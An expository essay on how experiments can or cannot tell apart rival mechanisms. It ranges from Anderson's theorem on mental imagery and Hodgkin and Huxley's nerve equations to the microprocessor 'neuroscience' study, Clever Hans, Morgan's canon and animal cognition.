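Each *f* is followed by an *f*⁻¹ that undoes it, so the rival gives the same response as the original to every stimulus. It also goes through corresponding stages, and if each stage takes as long as its counterpart, the response times match too.

Anderson did not think a real rival theory would have to be so roundabout. In an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, people judged whether a tilted letter was normal or mirror-reversed, and took longer the further it was from upright. The apparent explanation is that they were turning a picture in their minds. Anderson described another, in which the mind stores a list of the letter's lines, their lengths and the angles they make with its axis, then changes the angles in small steps until the letter is upright. He thought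 changing a number slowly was no more arbitrary than turning a picture slowly.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's conclusion did not follow from his theorem. Hayes-Roth denied that a reversible translation links the corresponding states of rival theories, and argued that differences in representation can cause qualitative differences in performance. For example, a picture made of coarse dots cannot record a difference smaller than a dot, while a description with exact numbers can. A theorist could make the description equally coarse, but that would be a different theory. Anderson's result guarantees only that *some* description theory will match a picture theory, so an experiment may still distinguish two theories that someone has actually proposed.

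Zenon Pylyshyn, a Canadian psychologist, rejected the claim that behaviour could not decide between programs that give the same answers. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, he thought the main evidence for choosing between them was "relative complexity evidence", which concerns which inputs take more work than others. For instance, a program that multiplies by repeated addition will slow down far more between 7 × 8 and 7 × 800 than one that works digit by digit.

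Anderson's theorem covers response times, but only because he assumes that *f*⁻¹, *T* and *f* together take the same time in the rival theory as *T* alone takes in the original. He conceded that knowledge of the brain might rule this out, though no such knowledge existed. Pylyshyn wanted theorists to establish independently which basic operations the mind has. In his view, what a person knows or wants should not alter a basic operation. Mental rotation would therefore not qualify if people turned images slowly because they knew that real objects take time to turn.

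The theorem is therefore correct about theories whose processes are unrestricted, and it matters less as other evidence restricts them. Such theories can still be tested because, as Anderson pointed out, an experiment can refute a theory together with all its equivalents. He thought that building a theory good enough to survive testing was a more worthwhile goal than choosing between pictures and propositions.

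### One at a time or all at once

A related dispute was about whether people compare several items one after another (serially) or all at once (in parallel). In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a short list of digits and then say whether a further digit was on it. Each extra item added about 38 milliseconds to the response time. Sternberg inferred that people check a list one item at a time.

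Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains why Sternberg's results do not show that people process items one at a time. Sternberg had ruled out parallel processing in which each item takes the same average time however many others there are. But people might instead process the items in parallel by sharing a fixed capacity among them.

A parallel process with limited capacity can imitate a serial one exactly. Suppose that people must finish every comparison, and that comparisons finish at random moments. In the serial version, the comparison in progress finishes at rate *v*. In the parallel version, *m* unfinished comparisons share the capacity, so each finishes at rate *v*/*m*. The total rate at which the next one finishes is *m* × *v*/*m* = *v*, the same as in the serial version. Both versions predict the same average times and the same random variation around them,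 so repeating the experiment with thousands of people would not distinguish them.

| Number of items | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Serial** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Parallel, shared capacity** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Parallel, unlimited capacity** | 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The figures are average times to finish all the comparisons, as multiples of the time for one comparison. They show that a straight line is evidence of limited capacity, which can come from a serial process or from other kinds of process. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, add that researchers must consider whether people stop as soon as they have an answer and whether work on one item affects another.

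Later experiments changed the task so that serial and parallel search would predict different response times. In one design, every item on the screen is a target, and people respond as soon as they find one. If they search serially, they need to check only the first item, so adding more should not change the response time. If they search in parallel with unlimited capacity, more targets should produce a faster response, because any of them may be the first to finish. Townsend judged that studies of this kind mostly supported parallel processing. A constant response time would have been less informative, because parallel search with a fixed shared capacity would also produce it.

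Another method limits the time available. Researchers show five items together for 200 milliseconds, or one after another for 200 milliseconds each. If people process items serially, they have only about 40 milliseconds for each item when all five appear together, so they should make more mistakes than when the items appear one at a time. Results from two groups of researchers supported parallel processing.

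A third method slows two parts of the task separately, for example by dimming one item and then another. If both parts normally take 100 milliseconds and each manipulation adds 50, the total times are:

| | Neither slowed | One slowed | Both slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Serial** | 200 | 250 | 300 |
| **Parallel, waiting for both** | 100 | 150 | 150 |

The two delays add up in a serial process but overlap in a parallel one. Real times vary from trial to trial, but Townsend reports a proof that the combined delay is still smaller than the sum of the two delays whenever the parallel processes are independent and both have to finish. This method keeps the number of items fixed, so it avoids the confusion that arose when Sternberg lengthened the list. However, it assumes that each manipulation slows only the part it is meant to slow.

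These methods have given different answers for different mental tasks. In experiments with another design, people seemed to compare simple patterns in parallel but had to compare complicated ones serially. Townsend thought that small changes in circumstances usually affect the results in psychology.

### What can break a tie, and what it costs

Trying new inputs is often easiest, but it helps only if the mechanisms respond differently to at least one of them. More presses would not help with the lamps, and more doses into the blood would not help with the drug models. A dose injected into the tissues would help, because the amount in the blood would initially rise at the rate *k*₁₂. Villaverde and colleagues note that some models with more complicated equations are unidentifiable with a constant input but identifiable with one that rises steadily. Researchers have to work out which inputs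 will be informative, and may be unable to deliver them safely.

Timing is an output that the original comparison left out. If the four-state lamp took slightly longer to get from state 4 back to state 1, an observer with a stopwatch could distinguish it from the two-state lamp. To infer a mechanism from times, however, an investigator needs to know how long its steps should take, which is what Anderson and Pylyshyn disagreed about.

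Measuring something inside the system can resolve the question directly, as tissue samples do for the drug, but may require surgery and a reliable way of converting readings into amounts. Even then, the measurement may not resolve it. By 1978 there was evidence that the right half of the brain is better at spatial tasks. Anderson pointed out that this half could be storing pictures, or it could hold the procedures for spatial tasks and apply them to propositions.

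An intervention changes the mechanism itself. If the drug's loss from the tissues were blocked, the blood curve in the top row of the table would not change, but in the bottom row the drug would stop leaving the body. Heating a crab's stomach circuit can likewise reveal differences that do not show in its normal rhythm. Interventions can harm the subject, and they mislead if they alter more than the researcher intended.

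Researchers can assume without a new experiment that the simplest mechanism is the right one, but the assumption adds no evidence. It would give the wrong number of states for the four-state lamp. Townsend also warned that researchers who describe a process as serial for convenience soon come to treat the description as fact. People may also disagree about which mechanism is simplest. When practice makes a search almost independent of the number of items, some researchers say that the search has changed from serial to parallel. Townsend thought it simpler to suppose that it had been parallel all along and had gained capacity.

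Anderson found that his criteria of simplicity and efficiency supported different theories. Storing everything as propositions was simpler, since one set of laws could then cover both words and pictures. But programmers had found it much faster to give each kind of data its own format, which suggested that three separate codes, for spatial, verbal and abstract information, would be more efficient.

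## What it takes to explain a performance

Equations can predict a system's behaviour closely without establishing its mechanism, because different equations might have predicted the same behaviour. The best-known case in biology is the nerve impulse, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described mathematically in 1952. Physiologists have since learned a lot about the parts involved, but philosophers still disagree about how much the equations explained.

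### The equations for the nerve impulse

A nerve impulse is a brief change in the voltage across a nerve fibre's membrane, and it travels along the fibre. Sodium ions flow in, then potassium ions flow out. The process is hard to study because the voltage affects how easily ions cross the membrane, and the ions that cross in turn change the voltage.

Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, relied on experiments that avoided this circularity. They used a voltage clamp, which holds the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre at a chosen voltage by supplying whatever current this takes, and measured that current. By comparing fibres in ordinary sea water with fibres in water where choline replaced the sodium, they worked out how much of the current each ion carried. They then divided each ion's current by the voltage driving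 it to get the membrane's conductance for that ion.

When the voltage changes, the potassium conductance rises only after a delay, but it starts to fall at once when the voltage returns to its resting level. Hodgkin and Huxley reproduced both features with two equations:

potassium conductance = *G*ₖ*n*⁴

d*n*/d*t* = α(1 − *n*) − β*n*

*G*ₖ is the maximum conductance, *n* is a number between 0 and 1, and the rates α and β depend only on the voltage. Suppose that *n* starts at 0 and rises towards 1. After half a time constant, or 0.5/(α + β), *n* has reached 0.393, but the conductance is only 0.393⁴ ≈ 0.024 of its maximum, so its rise is delayed. When *n* decays exponentially towards 0, its fourth power is a faster exponential, so the conductance falls without a delay.

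Hodgkin and Huxley did not measure *n*. They recorded the conductance at 12 voltages, chose the values of α and β that best fitted each curve, and then found simple formulas relating these values to the voltage. They used the fourth power as a compromise, because the measured conductance rose with slightly more delay than the equations gave, and they thought a fifth or sixth power might fit better but would not be worth the extra complication.

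The choice makes little difference to the curve. If a fourth-power curve and a sixth-power curve both start from zero and reach half their final value at the same moment, they compare as follows:

| Time, as a multiple of the time to reach half | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fourth power** | 13% | 50% | 90% |
| **Sixth power** | 9% | 50% | 93% |

The sodium conductance rises and then falls again while the voltage stays constant, so its equation needs two variables, *m*³*h*, where *m* rises and *h* declines. Hodgkin and Huxley could have used one variable with a more complicated equation, but found two easier to apply. For a patch of membrane with no current from outside, everything then comes together in:

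*C* d*V*/d*t* = −*G*ₖ*n*⁴(*V* − *V*ₖ) − *G*ₙₐ*m*³*h*(*V* − *V*ₙₐ) − *G*ₗ(*V* − *V*ₗ)

*V* is the voltage relative to rest, and *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three terms on the right are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak. *V*ₖ, *V*ₙₐ and *V*ₗ are the voltages at which each current stops.

Hodgkin and Huxley took all their constants from clamped fibres, in which no impulse was travelling, and then calculated what an unclamped fibre should do. To find the speed of an impulse, they guessed a value and worked through the equations step by step, changing the guess until the calculated voltage returned to rest instead of heading towards infinity. For one fibre, nearly half a millimetre across, they calculated a speed of 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. The equations gave roughly the right shape for the impulse and the right recovery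 period after it. They also reproduced the impulse that a fibre fires when an inward current through its membrane suddenly stops.

The calculations were less accurate for the exchange of potassium between the fibre and its surroundings, which they overestimated. Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation for this error.

### What the fit showed about the membrane

The equations suggest a physical mechanism in which potassium can cross only where four charged particles are all in the right position. If each is there a fraction *n* of the time, the chance that all four are in place is *n*⁴. Hodgkin and Huxley described this mechanism but thought it unlikely to be correct. They expected that equations of a very different form would have done equally well, and wrote that the success of their own equations was "no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they tentatively had in mind.

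This caution concerned how the membrane changes its conductance. They still claimed to have established that fairly simple voltage-controlled changes in conductance are enough to explain the impulse and the other effects they had calculated.

Hodgkin and Huxley also used their measurements to rule out one mechanism. They had originally supposed that sodium crossed the membrane on negatively charged carrier molecules. When the voltage changed, these carriers would have had to move inwards before releasing any sodium, which would first have produced a large outward current. The recordings showed no such current, but sodium might still have crossed with the help of some other carrier.

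Hodgkin and Huxley could also estimate the charge on the moving part. The sodium conductance could increase by a factor of e (about 2.7) for a change of only 4 millivolts. A particle with a single charge would need about 25 millivolts for the same effect, so the moving part had to behave as if it carried about six charges. Its movement should produce a small current, which they had not detected.

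Physiologists first recorded the gating current in 1973, according to *Fifty years of gating currents and channel gating*. Catacuzzeno and Franciolini (2022) report in *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* that biologists cloned several voltage-gated channels in the early 1980s and found that they share a design with four similar units. In each unit, a segment carrying four to seven positive charges acts as the voltage sensor.

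Nobody could have counted the potassium channel's four units from the curves, even though the number matches the fourth power in Hodgkin and Huxley's equation. A fifth or sixth power would have fitted the curves slightly better, but they stopped at four for convenience. The sodium channel also has four units, although its equation contains three activating particles and one separate blocking particle.

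In their 1952 text, Hodgkin and Huxley also supposed that the particles were negative and moved inwards, although *Voltage gated sodium and calcium channels* says they proposed positive particles moving outwards. The two movements are equivalent from outside, since both carry the same current in the same direction. The estimate of six charges was too low, as later measurements on sodium channels found 12 to 16.

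### Does a model have to match the parts?

The philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan hold that a model explains a phenomenon only so far as its terms correspond to the parts and activities that produce it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who can explain a phenomenon knows what produces it, and so can say how it would change if some part were different.
2. A model can predict a phenomenon accurately without providing this knowledge, as the line fitted to the lizards' temperatures does.
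3. What such a model lacks is a correspondence between its variables and the parts and activities of the mechanism, and between its equations and the causal relations among them.
4. A model therefore explains to the extent that it has this correspondence.

A model can simplify or leave out details and still explain the part of the mechanism that it represents.

By this standard, the nerve equations in 1952 explained how changes in conductance produce an impulse, because Hodgkin and Huxley could measure or control the voltage, the stored charge and the flows of sodium and potassium. The equations only described how the conductance changes, because the variable *n* had no known counterpart. This is close to what Hodgkin and Huxley claimed for them.

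If *n* corresponds, at least roughly, to the position of the four voltage sensors discovered later, then it already did so in 1952, and the potassium term was an explanation even though nobody could recognise it as one. Craver and Kaplan's condition specifies what makes a model explanatory, but researchers also need evidence that a model meets it. A good fit does not provide that evidence, as the choice between the fourth and sixth powers shows.

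Couch (2023), in *Clarifying the relation between mechanistic explanations and reductionism*, describes the mechanism of the impulse as a sequence in which channels open, ions enter, the voltage changes, and other channels open or close in response. He stresses that no ion or channel sends a signal by itself, and that what a channel does depends on conditions elsewhere in the cell. An account of the channel alone would therefore not explain the impulse, because it would leave out how the parts are organised. The membrane equation describes that organisation by showing how each current changes the voltage that controls the others.

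Robert Batterman and Collin Rice reject the requirement that a model's terms match the system's parts. Systems with very different parts often behave alike, and describing the parts of one does not explain why the others behave the same way. Explaining that requires showing which differences between the systems do not affect the behaviour. Batterman and Rice argue that a model that shows this can explain the behaviour even if it represents the parts badly.

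One of Batterman and Rice's examples is a computer model in which particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid. Real fluids contain no such grid, but the model reproduces their large-scale flow. They think the model explains this flow because physicists can show that the small-scale differences do not affect it. Frank explains in a similar way why the Hill equation fits so many reactions.

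Mazviita Chirimuuta makes a related case from neuroscience. In many parts of the brain, a neuron's response seems to be divided by the combined activity of its neighbours, and different physical processes appear to carry out this division. She argues that we can explain why neurons perform this calculation by showing that it codes information efficiently, without explaining how they perform it.

Defenders of mechanism have answers to both. Efficiency may explain what good a calculation does, which is Tinbergen's question about survival value, but his question about causation remains. The hopping particles conserve momentum when they collide, as particles in a real fluid do, so the model corresponds to the fluid in a respect that matters. Batterman and Rice reply that listing common features is not enough. In their view, the demonstration that everything else is irrelevant explains the shared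 behaviour.

In the membrane equation for the nerve impulse, *n* affects the voltage only through the potassium conductance. Any other device that produced the same conductance at every moment, whatever the voltage had been, would produce the same impulse. This is why Hodgkin and Huxley could calculate an impulse without knowing what a channel was made of.

The demonstration does not explain why the conductance rises with a delay, or what would happen to it if a mutation removed charges from the sensor. Answering those questions requires the details of the channel. The nerve case also leaves open whether a model could explain with hardly any correspondence to the parts, because the equations that make the channel's details irrelevant still refer to real ions and a real membrane. In this case the two sides mostly disagree about which question an explanation should answer, and Craver and Kaplan's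 account is more useful for saying what physiologists did not know in 1952.

### A processor with every part in view

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tests whether complete data about a system's parts is enough to explain its performance, if a good fit is not. The test system was the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understand. It was used in the Apple I, and the nearly identical MOS 6507 ran the Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its wiring and written a simulation accurate enough to run real games.

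Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. They could record all 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) at every moment, which no one can do with the neurons of a large brain. They already knew that a successful account would describe how the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out by moving or combining numbers, and fetches the next.

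In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn, much as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to part of a brain. They forced the transistor to stay on and checked whether the processor still drew the first frame of each game.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| One game stopped | 186 |
| Two games stopped | 200 |
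| All three games stopped | 1,560 |

(The published numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the total.)

Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to conclude from these results alone that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors", whose function is to run that game. The transistors belong to circuits that do simple jobs such as adding, and any program can use them.

Suppose three programs each do one sum in binary: 2 + 1, 3 + 1 and 4 + 1. Only 3 + 1 requires carrying a digit, because both numbers end in 1. If damage to a transistor stops the carrying, only the second program fails, so the transistor appears to be specific to 3 + 1. It would also be needed for 5 + 1 and 7 + 1, which nobody tested. The experiment correctly shows that the 3 + 1 program needs the transistor. The mistake is to assume that the machine divides its work into the same tasks the tester chose.

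The 1,565 transistors with no effect are equally easy to misread. Drawing a first frame uses only some of a processor's capabilities, and forcing a transistor to stay on would have no effect if it is normally on at the critical moments.

Jonas and Kording also tried several methods that neuroscientists use to analyse recordings and wiring:

| Method | Result | What engineers know about the chip |
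|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | There is only one physical type, used in different circuits |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors responded strongly to brightness | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting it |
| Averaging activity within regions | Each region had its own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
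| Testing whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | Some real influences between circuits, but also a missing one | The circuit that holds results does affect the other stores |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns followed the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they do not reveal how the chip carries out instructions |

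Some of these results were true, and no one could have built the simulation without the wiring diagram. But none of the analyses revealed the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions.

The simulation is an awkward case for Craver and Kaplan. Its variables correspond to real transistors and wires, and its rules to real causal relations, so it appears to meet their condition better than almost any model in biology. Yet Jonas and Kording, who had the simulation from the start, did not count it as an understanding of how the processor computes. A defender of mechanism can reply that an explanation must pick out the parts relevant to a particular behaviour and show how they are organised, while the simulation includes everything. That seems right, but it implies that correspondence is not sufficient. Someone must still work out which groups of transistors act together as an adder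 or a store.

Jonas and Kording also advise caution about generalising from the chip to brains. Engineers designed the chip, its transistors are all alike, and its intact parts do not take over from damaged ones. Jonas and Kording argue that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. This makes the methods' failure on the chip worrying, though it does not prove that they fail on brains, where regions may be more specialised. Researchers who study the internal workings of artificial neural networks face a similar problem.

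### Lazebnik's radio

Jonas and Kording took their idea from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in a 2002 essay whether a biologist could fix a radio. By their account, he imagined biologists shooting many identical radios with metal particles at short range, then matching the damaged components to the resulting faults. Such a study could identify many components that a radio needs in order to play, without explaining how it turns a signal into sound.

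Lazebnik's test of understanding was whether someone could repair the radio. The test is useful because it requires more than a list of essential parts, but a patient person could pass it by replacing components until the radio worked. Jonas and Kording discuss a stricter test, in which an investigator must understand a component well enough to build a synthetic replacement from a description of its inputs, its outputs and how it turns one into the other. Even passing this test can leave the original component's mechanism unexplained, as with any black box.

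They replaced Lazebnik's radio with a processor because a radio is much simpler than a nervous system. The change also let them run the experiment he had only imagined and check the results against a known answer.

### Should the study of behaviour come first?

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, use the processor study to argue more broadly that neuroscientists have become too ready to treat control over a behaviour as an explanation of it. In most cases, they argue, researchers should analyse the task and the behaviour in detail and work out what procedure the animal might be using before looking for the neurons that carry it out.

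Krakauer and colleagues give several reasons. One is degeneracy, and another is that the same circuit can contribute to different behaviours, so identifying a circuit does not identify the procedure. Neural tissue can also produce patterns of activity that no animal uses in nature, and an artificial task may elicit those instead of the ones that matter. An experiment showing that a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour identifies what can start or stop it, but does not supply the rules an engineer would need to build a robot that behaves the same way. They complain that verbs such as "mediates" or "underlies" often obscure this gap in papers, because they merely restate the causal result.

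Krakauer and colleagues' best example is how barn owls locate sounds in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way to turn this time difference into a direction. In his scheme, signals from the two ears travel along paths with different delays to a row of cells, each of which responds only when both signals arrive together. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds early, the cell that responds is the one whose path from the left ear takes 100 microseconds longer than its path from the right. Later experiments largely confirmed this scheme in the owl's brain. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that recordings and anatomy alone would have led anyone to the scheme.

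Another example is the slowness of movement in Parkinson's disease. Loss of dopamine causes it, and drugs that restore dopamine partly reverse it, but this does not explain why less dopamine makes people move slowly. Experiments suggested that patients had less implicit motivation to move fast, because they weighed effort and accuracy differently. Researchers then designed similar tasks for mice and found cells whose activity correlated with the vigour of movement. Suppressing those cells made the mice move less vigorously.

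Krakauer and colleagues object that the processor starting up a game for a few seconds, with no player, hardly counts as behaviour. They would first study, as an engineer might, how objects move on the screen, how the score changes and how the game responds to the joystick. The investigator could then ask how the chip carries out each of these functions.

Krakauer and colleagues oppose treating molecular biology as the model for neuroscience, an approach they say the philosopher John Bickle advocates. Couch describes a "ruthlessly reductionist" position of this kind, according to which only the lowest-level parts really matter, and rejects it because parts behave differently when organised into a whole. But someone can defend causal manipulation without holding that position, since researchers can manipulate a whole cell, for instance by stimulating it electrically, as well as a single molecule.

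Owls and gerbils both locate sounds by their timing, but Krakauer and colleagues report that they use different procedures and different circuits. Analysing the task could not have revealed this, because the task is the same for both animals. Anderson makes the same point in general terms with a theorem about mental images, which shows that a rival theory with suitable processes can match any pattern of responses. Researchers can propose a procedure by analysing behaviour, but they have to record from an animal's circuits or disturb them to find out whether the animal uses it.

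The voltage clamp is further evidence for this side. Nothing in nature holds the voltage of a squid's nerve constant for several milliseconds, so the responses that Hodgkin and Huxley recorded were as artificial as any that Krakauer and colleagues warn against. This unnatural condition allowed them to separate causes that are always entangled in a working nerve, and the resulting equations predicted the natural impulse.

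The processor study is also weaker evidence against manipulation than it first appears. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and recorded only whether a picture appeared. They thought disabling transistors would have been far more informative if they could have controlled which instructions the chip was carrying out, for example by making it repeat one arithmetical operation. That would still be causal manipulation, but with a better task. Nobody has tried the alternative on the same chip. A study of how the games are played might suggest that the processor must detect collisions and keep score, but the game's program does both, and the same processor could run a spreadsheet.

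Krakauer and colleagues accept that manipulation is needed to test causes, so the remaining dispute is mainly about the order of work. Their advice is strongest where researchers do not yet know what a system is doing, as with Jonas and Kording's transistors that respond to brightness without controlling it. It is weaker where the behaviour is already well described. Hodgkin and Huxley had precise recordings of the impulse before they began and did not need to know what message it carried.

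## Success without the expected ability, and ability without visible success

Researchers who study a behaviour before its mechanism, as Krakauer and colleagues advise, have to decide which ability the behaviour shows. They may credit an animal with an ability it did not use when it succeeded by some other means, or deny it an ability it has when something else made it fail.

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the usual terms for this problem, competence and performance (Firestone, 2020, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*). Competence is what someone knows about their language, and performance is what they do with that knowledge on a particular occasion. Native English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" although they know the past tense of "swim". They also get lost in "The cheese that the mouse that the cat chased ate was stale", even though it only applies the rule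 behind "The cheese that the mouse ate was stale" twice. Firestone attributes such failures to limits on memory and attention. By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks knowledge of the language.

Psychologists now apply the distinction between competence and performance to infants and animals, using "competence" to mean any underlying capacity. The danger is that they can excuse every failure by appealing to a hidden competence. The excuse is worth taking seriously only if they name the obstacle and predict how the infant or animal will perform without it.

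### A horse that seemed to do arithmetic

In Berlin in 1904, a horse called Hans appeared to add, read, name musical notes and work out the day of the week for any date. He gave most of his answers by tapping his right forefoot. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him much as people teach children, and investigators found no sign of deliberate trickery.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing whether the horse could answer without help. He alternated questions whose answers the questioner knew with questions whose answers the questioner did not know, so that tiredness or unfamiliar surroundings could not explain a difference between the two kinds. For the addition test, he and von Osten each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so only Hans could have known the sum.

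| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping a number shown on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Finding a named word among several placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

In one series von Osten held up five cards without looking at them himself. The cards showed 8, 4, 7, 10 and 3, and Hans tapped 14, 8, 9, 17 and 9. He tapped too many times for every card, as one would expect of a horse waiting for a signal to stop.

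To find out which sense Hans relied on, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, but in only two of the 35 in which he certainly could not. In another 11 tests, nobody could be sure whether he saw the questioner, because he strained so hard to look round.

With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, Hans was right in 24% of the 25 tests in which he could not see the questioner, and in 72% of the 39 tests in which it was doubtful whether he could. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as ones in which the horse could not see. That would have raised Hans's score without seeing the questioner to about 53%, and could have led to the opposite conclusion, that he did not need to see the questioner.

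Pfungst eventually spotted the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked slightly upwards, and Hans stopped. Von Osten was unaware of these movements, and other successful questioners made them too. The horse failed when Pfungst suppressed his own movements, and Pfungst could get any answer he liked by making them deliberately.

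This last experiment is stronger evidence than the timing. Observers with stopwatches found that the head movement usually came before the horse's response when Pfungst asked the questions, but the order was much less consistent for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest.

Hans was therefore skilled at detecting movements that people missed even when they watched closely, not at arithmetic. Neural networks can also score well by relying on unintended cues, as a later section describes.

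Pfungst went further and concluded that Hans could not count at all. The evidence for this is weaker, because it shows only that Hans was not counting in these tests. His training had rewarded him for watching people, and he had no reason to count while that worked.

### Whether ravens know when they can be seen

Ravens hide food and steal each other's, and they protect their stores more carefully when another raven is watching. Researchers still disagree about why. The ravens may understand what another bird can see. A simpler explanation is that they have learned to react to the direction in which the other bird is looking. Both explanations predict the same precautions whenever a rival is in view.

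In 2016 Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues reported an experiment that removed this cue. Their ravens first learned to look through a peephole into the next room. Later, while hiding food, they could hear other ravens next door but not see them. They guarded their food only when the peephole was open. Since they could see no rival, they could not have been reacting to the direction of another bird's gaze.

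A sceptic can still suggest that an open peephole looks something like an open window, through which other birds had watched the test birds before. Experimenters could test this by keeping an object's appearance the same and varying only what the animal has learned by looking through it. In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues did this with apes. Some apes had learned that a barrier blocked their view, while others had learned that a similar-looking barrier was see-through from close up. All the apes then watched a film in which a man was behind such a barrier when the object he wanted disappeared from its hiding place. The apes whose barrier had blocked their view tended to expect him to look where he had last seen the object, but the others did not.

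The barriers looked alike in the film, so a rule based on their appearance would not explain this difference. The apes seem to have used their own experience to predict what the man would do. This rules out many simpler explanations, but leaves open whether apes think about other minds as people do.

### A canon for interpreting animals

Morgan's canon is the best-known rule against overestimating animals' mental abilities. Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894) that we may never interpret an action as the work of "a higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret it as the work of one "which stands lower in the psychological scale".

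In a later edition Morgan replaced "faculty" with "processes", because he did not want to suggest that the mind consists of separate compartments. He also required that the lower interpretation be fair, and added that the canon does not forbid explaining a particular action by a higher process if there is already independent evidence that the animal has that process.

He illustrated the problem by imagining a chronometer that tries to understand other timepieces without being able to open them. It knows only its own works, so it would assume every clock has a mainspring and a balance wheel. It would be wrong about a kitchen clock, which runs on weights and a pendulum. People have the same difficulty with animals because the only mind they know directly is their own.

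Morgan's argument for the canon depends on evolution. An animal's abilities need not be a scaled-down set of human ones. A dog might surpass us in one ability, fall short in another and lack a third because it had not yet evolved in the dog's ancestors. We therefore need evidence of a higher ability before we attribute it to an animal.

Morgan wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", though many readers have taken his canon to mean that the simplest explanation is the best. A sudden crack in the earth, for example, would be a simpler explanation of the Grand Canyon than slow erosion by a river. He thought that attributing an animal's cleverness to reason was often the simpler explanation too, and that this made it tempting.

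Different measures of simplicity can also favour different explanations. Suppose that people and chimpanzees solve a problem in the same way, and that people do it by understanding causes. The explanation with the fewest mental processes in the chimpanzee would involve only learned associations. The explanation with the fewest evolutionary changes might be that both species inherited an understanding of causes from a common ancestor. In *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology*, Voudouris (2025) questions whether "associative" and "cognitive" name two basic kinds of process, and argues that the division is an artefact of how psychologists come up with hypotheses.

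Another objection is that the canon guards against only one kind of bias. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for blindness to the humanlike characteristics of animals, or the animal-like characteristics of people. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the related mistake of judging whether an animal has an ability against an exaggerated idea of how well people normally perform.

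Someone who lowers their voice when a colleague looks up may only be reacting to the colleague's head movement. If this counts as understanding other minds in a person, it is unfair to demand more of a raven. Buckner recommends the philosopher David Hume's principle that when people and animals show the same mental operation, any hypothesis about it should apply to both.

The critics are right that the canon cannot decide between two explanations that fit the same results, but researchers can still use it to choose which controls to include. Pfungst did not need to assume the simpler explanation of Hans, because his experiments gave results that the other explanation could not account for. When no such experiment is available, the question remains open, and choosing the lower process by default makes researchers more likely to overlook an ability the animal has.

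### A cockatoo that left the box shut

*Mechanical Problem Solving in Goffin's Cockatoos* (Baum, Rössler and colleagues, 2024) describes an animal failing at something it had already learned. Three cockatoos had to open a box containing a piece of cashew nut. A wheel blocked a bar, and the bar blocked the door. Before testing, each bird had learned to push the bar aside and open the door within a minute. In his seventh session, one bird, Muki, removed the wheel but failed to move the bar in the remaining 12 minutes. Someone who saw only those 12 minutes might have concluded that he did not know how the bar worked.

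Baum and colleagues divided the time a bird took to open the box into three factors:

*T* = *M* × *E* × Δ

*M* is the total number of times the bird touched the box, divided by the number of touches on the part it needed to move next. *E* is the number of these correctly aimed touches the bird needed, and Δ is the average time between touches. The study uses *M* as a measure of strategy, *E* of physical skill and Δ of engagement with the task.

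Suppose a bird needs ten correctly aimed touches to solve the puzzle, aims half of its touches correctly and touches the box every 6 seconds. It will take 2 × 10 × 6 = 120 seconds. If it touches the box only every 30 seconds, it will take 600 seconds, with no change in strategy or skill. A comparison based on time alone would make it look five times worse at the puzzle.

The formula is true by definition, so it can't show what causes a long gap between touches. The bird may have lost interest, or it may be looking at the box and working out what to do. Baum and colleagues propose collecting constraints that any adequate model must meet, and do not claim to have found the mechanism.

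### Patients who follow commands without moving

Mistaking a failure to respond for a lack of ability can have serious consequences after a brain injury. Doctors normally test awareness at the bedside, for instance by asking the patient to move a hand. A patient who understood the request but could not move would fail this test. Patients in a vegetative state are awake at times but show no sign of awareness. In *Brain scan allows unconscious patient to communicate*, Ledford quotes the neuroscientist Adrian Owen as saying that the diagnosis rests on a lack of evidence.

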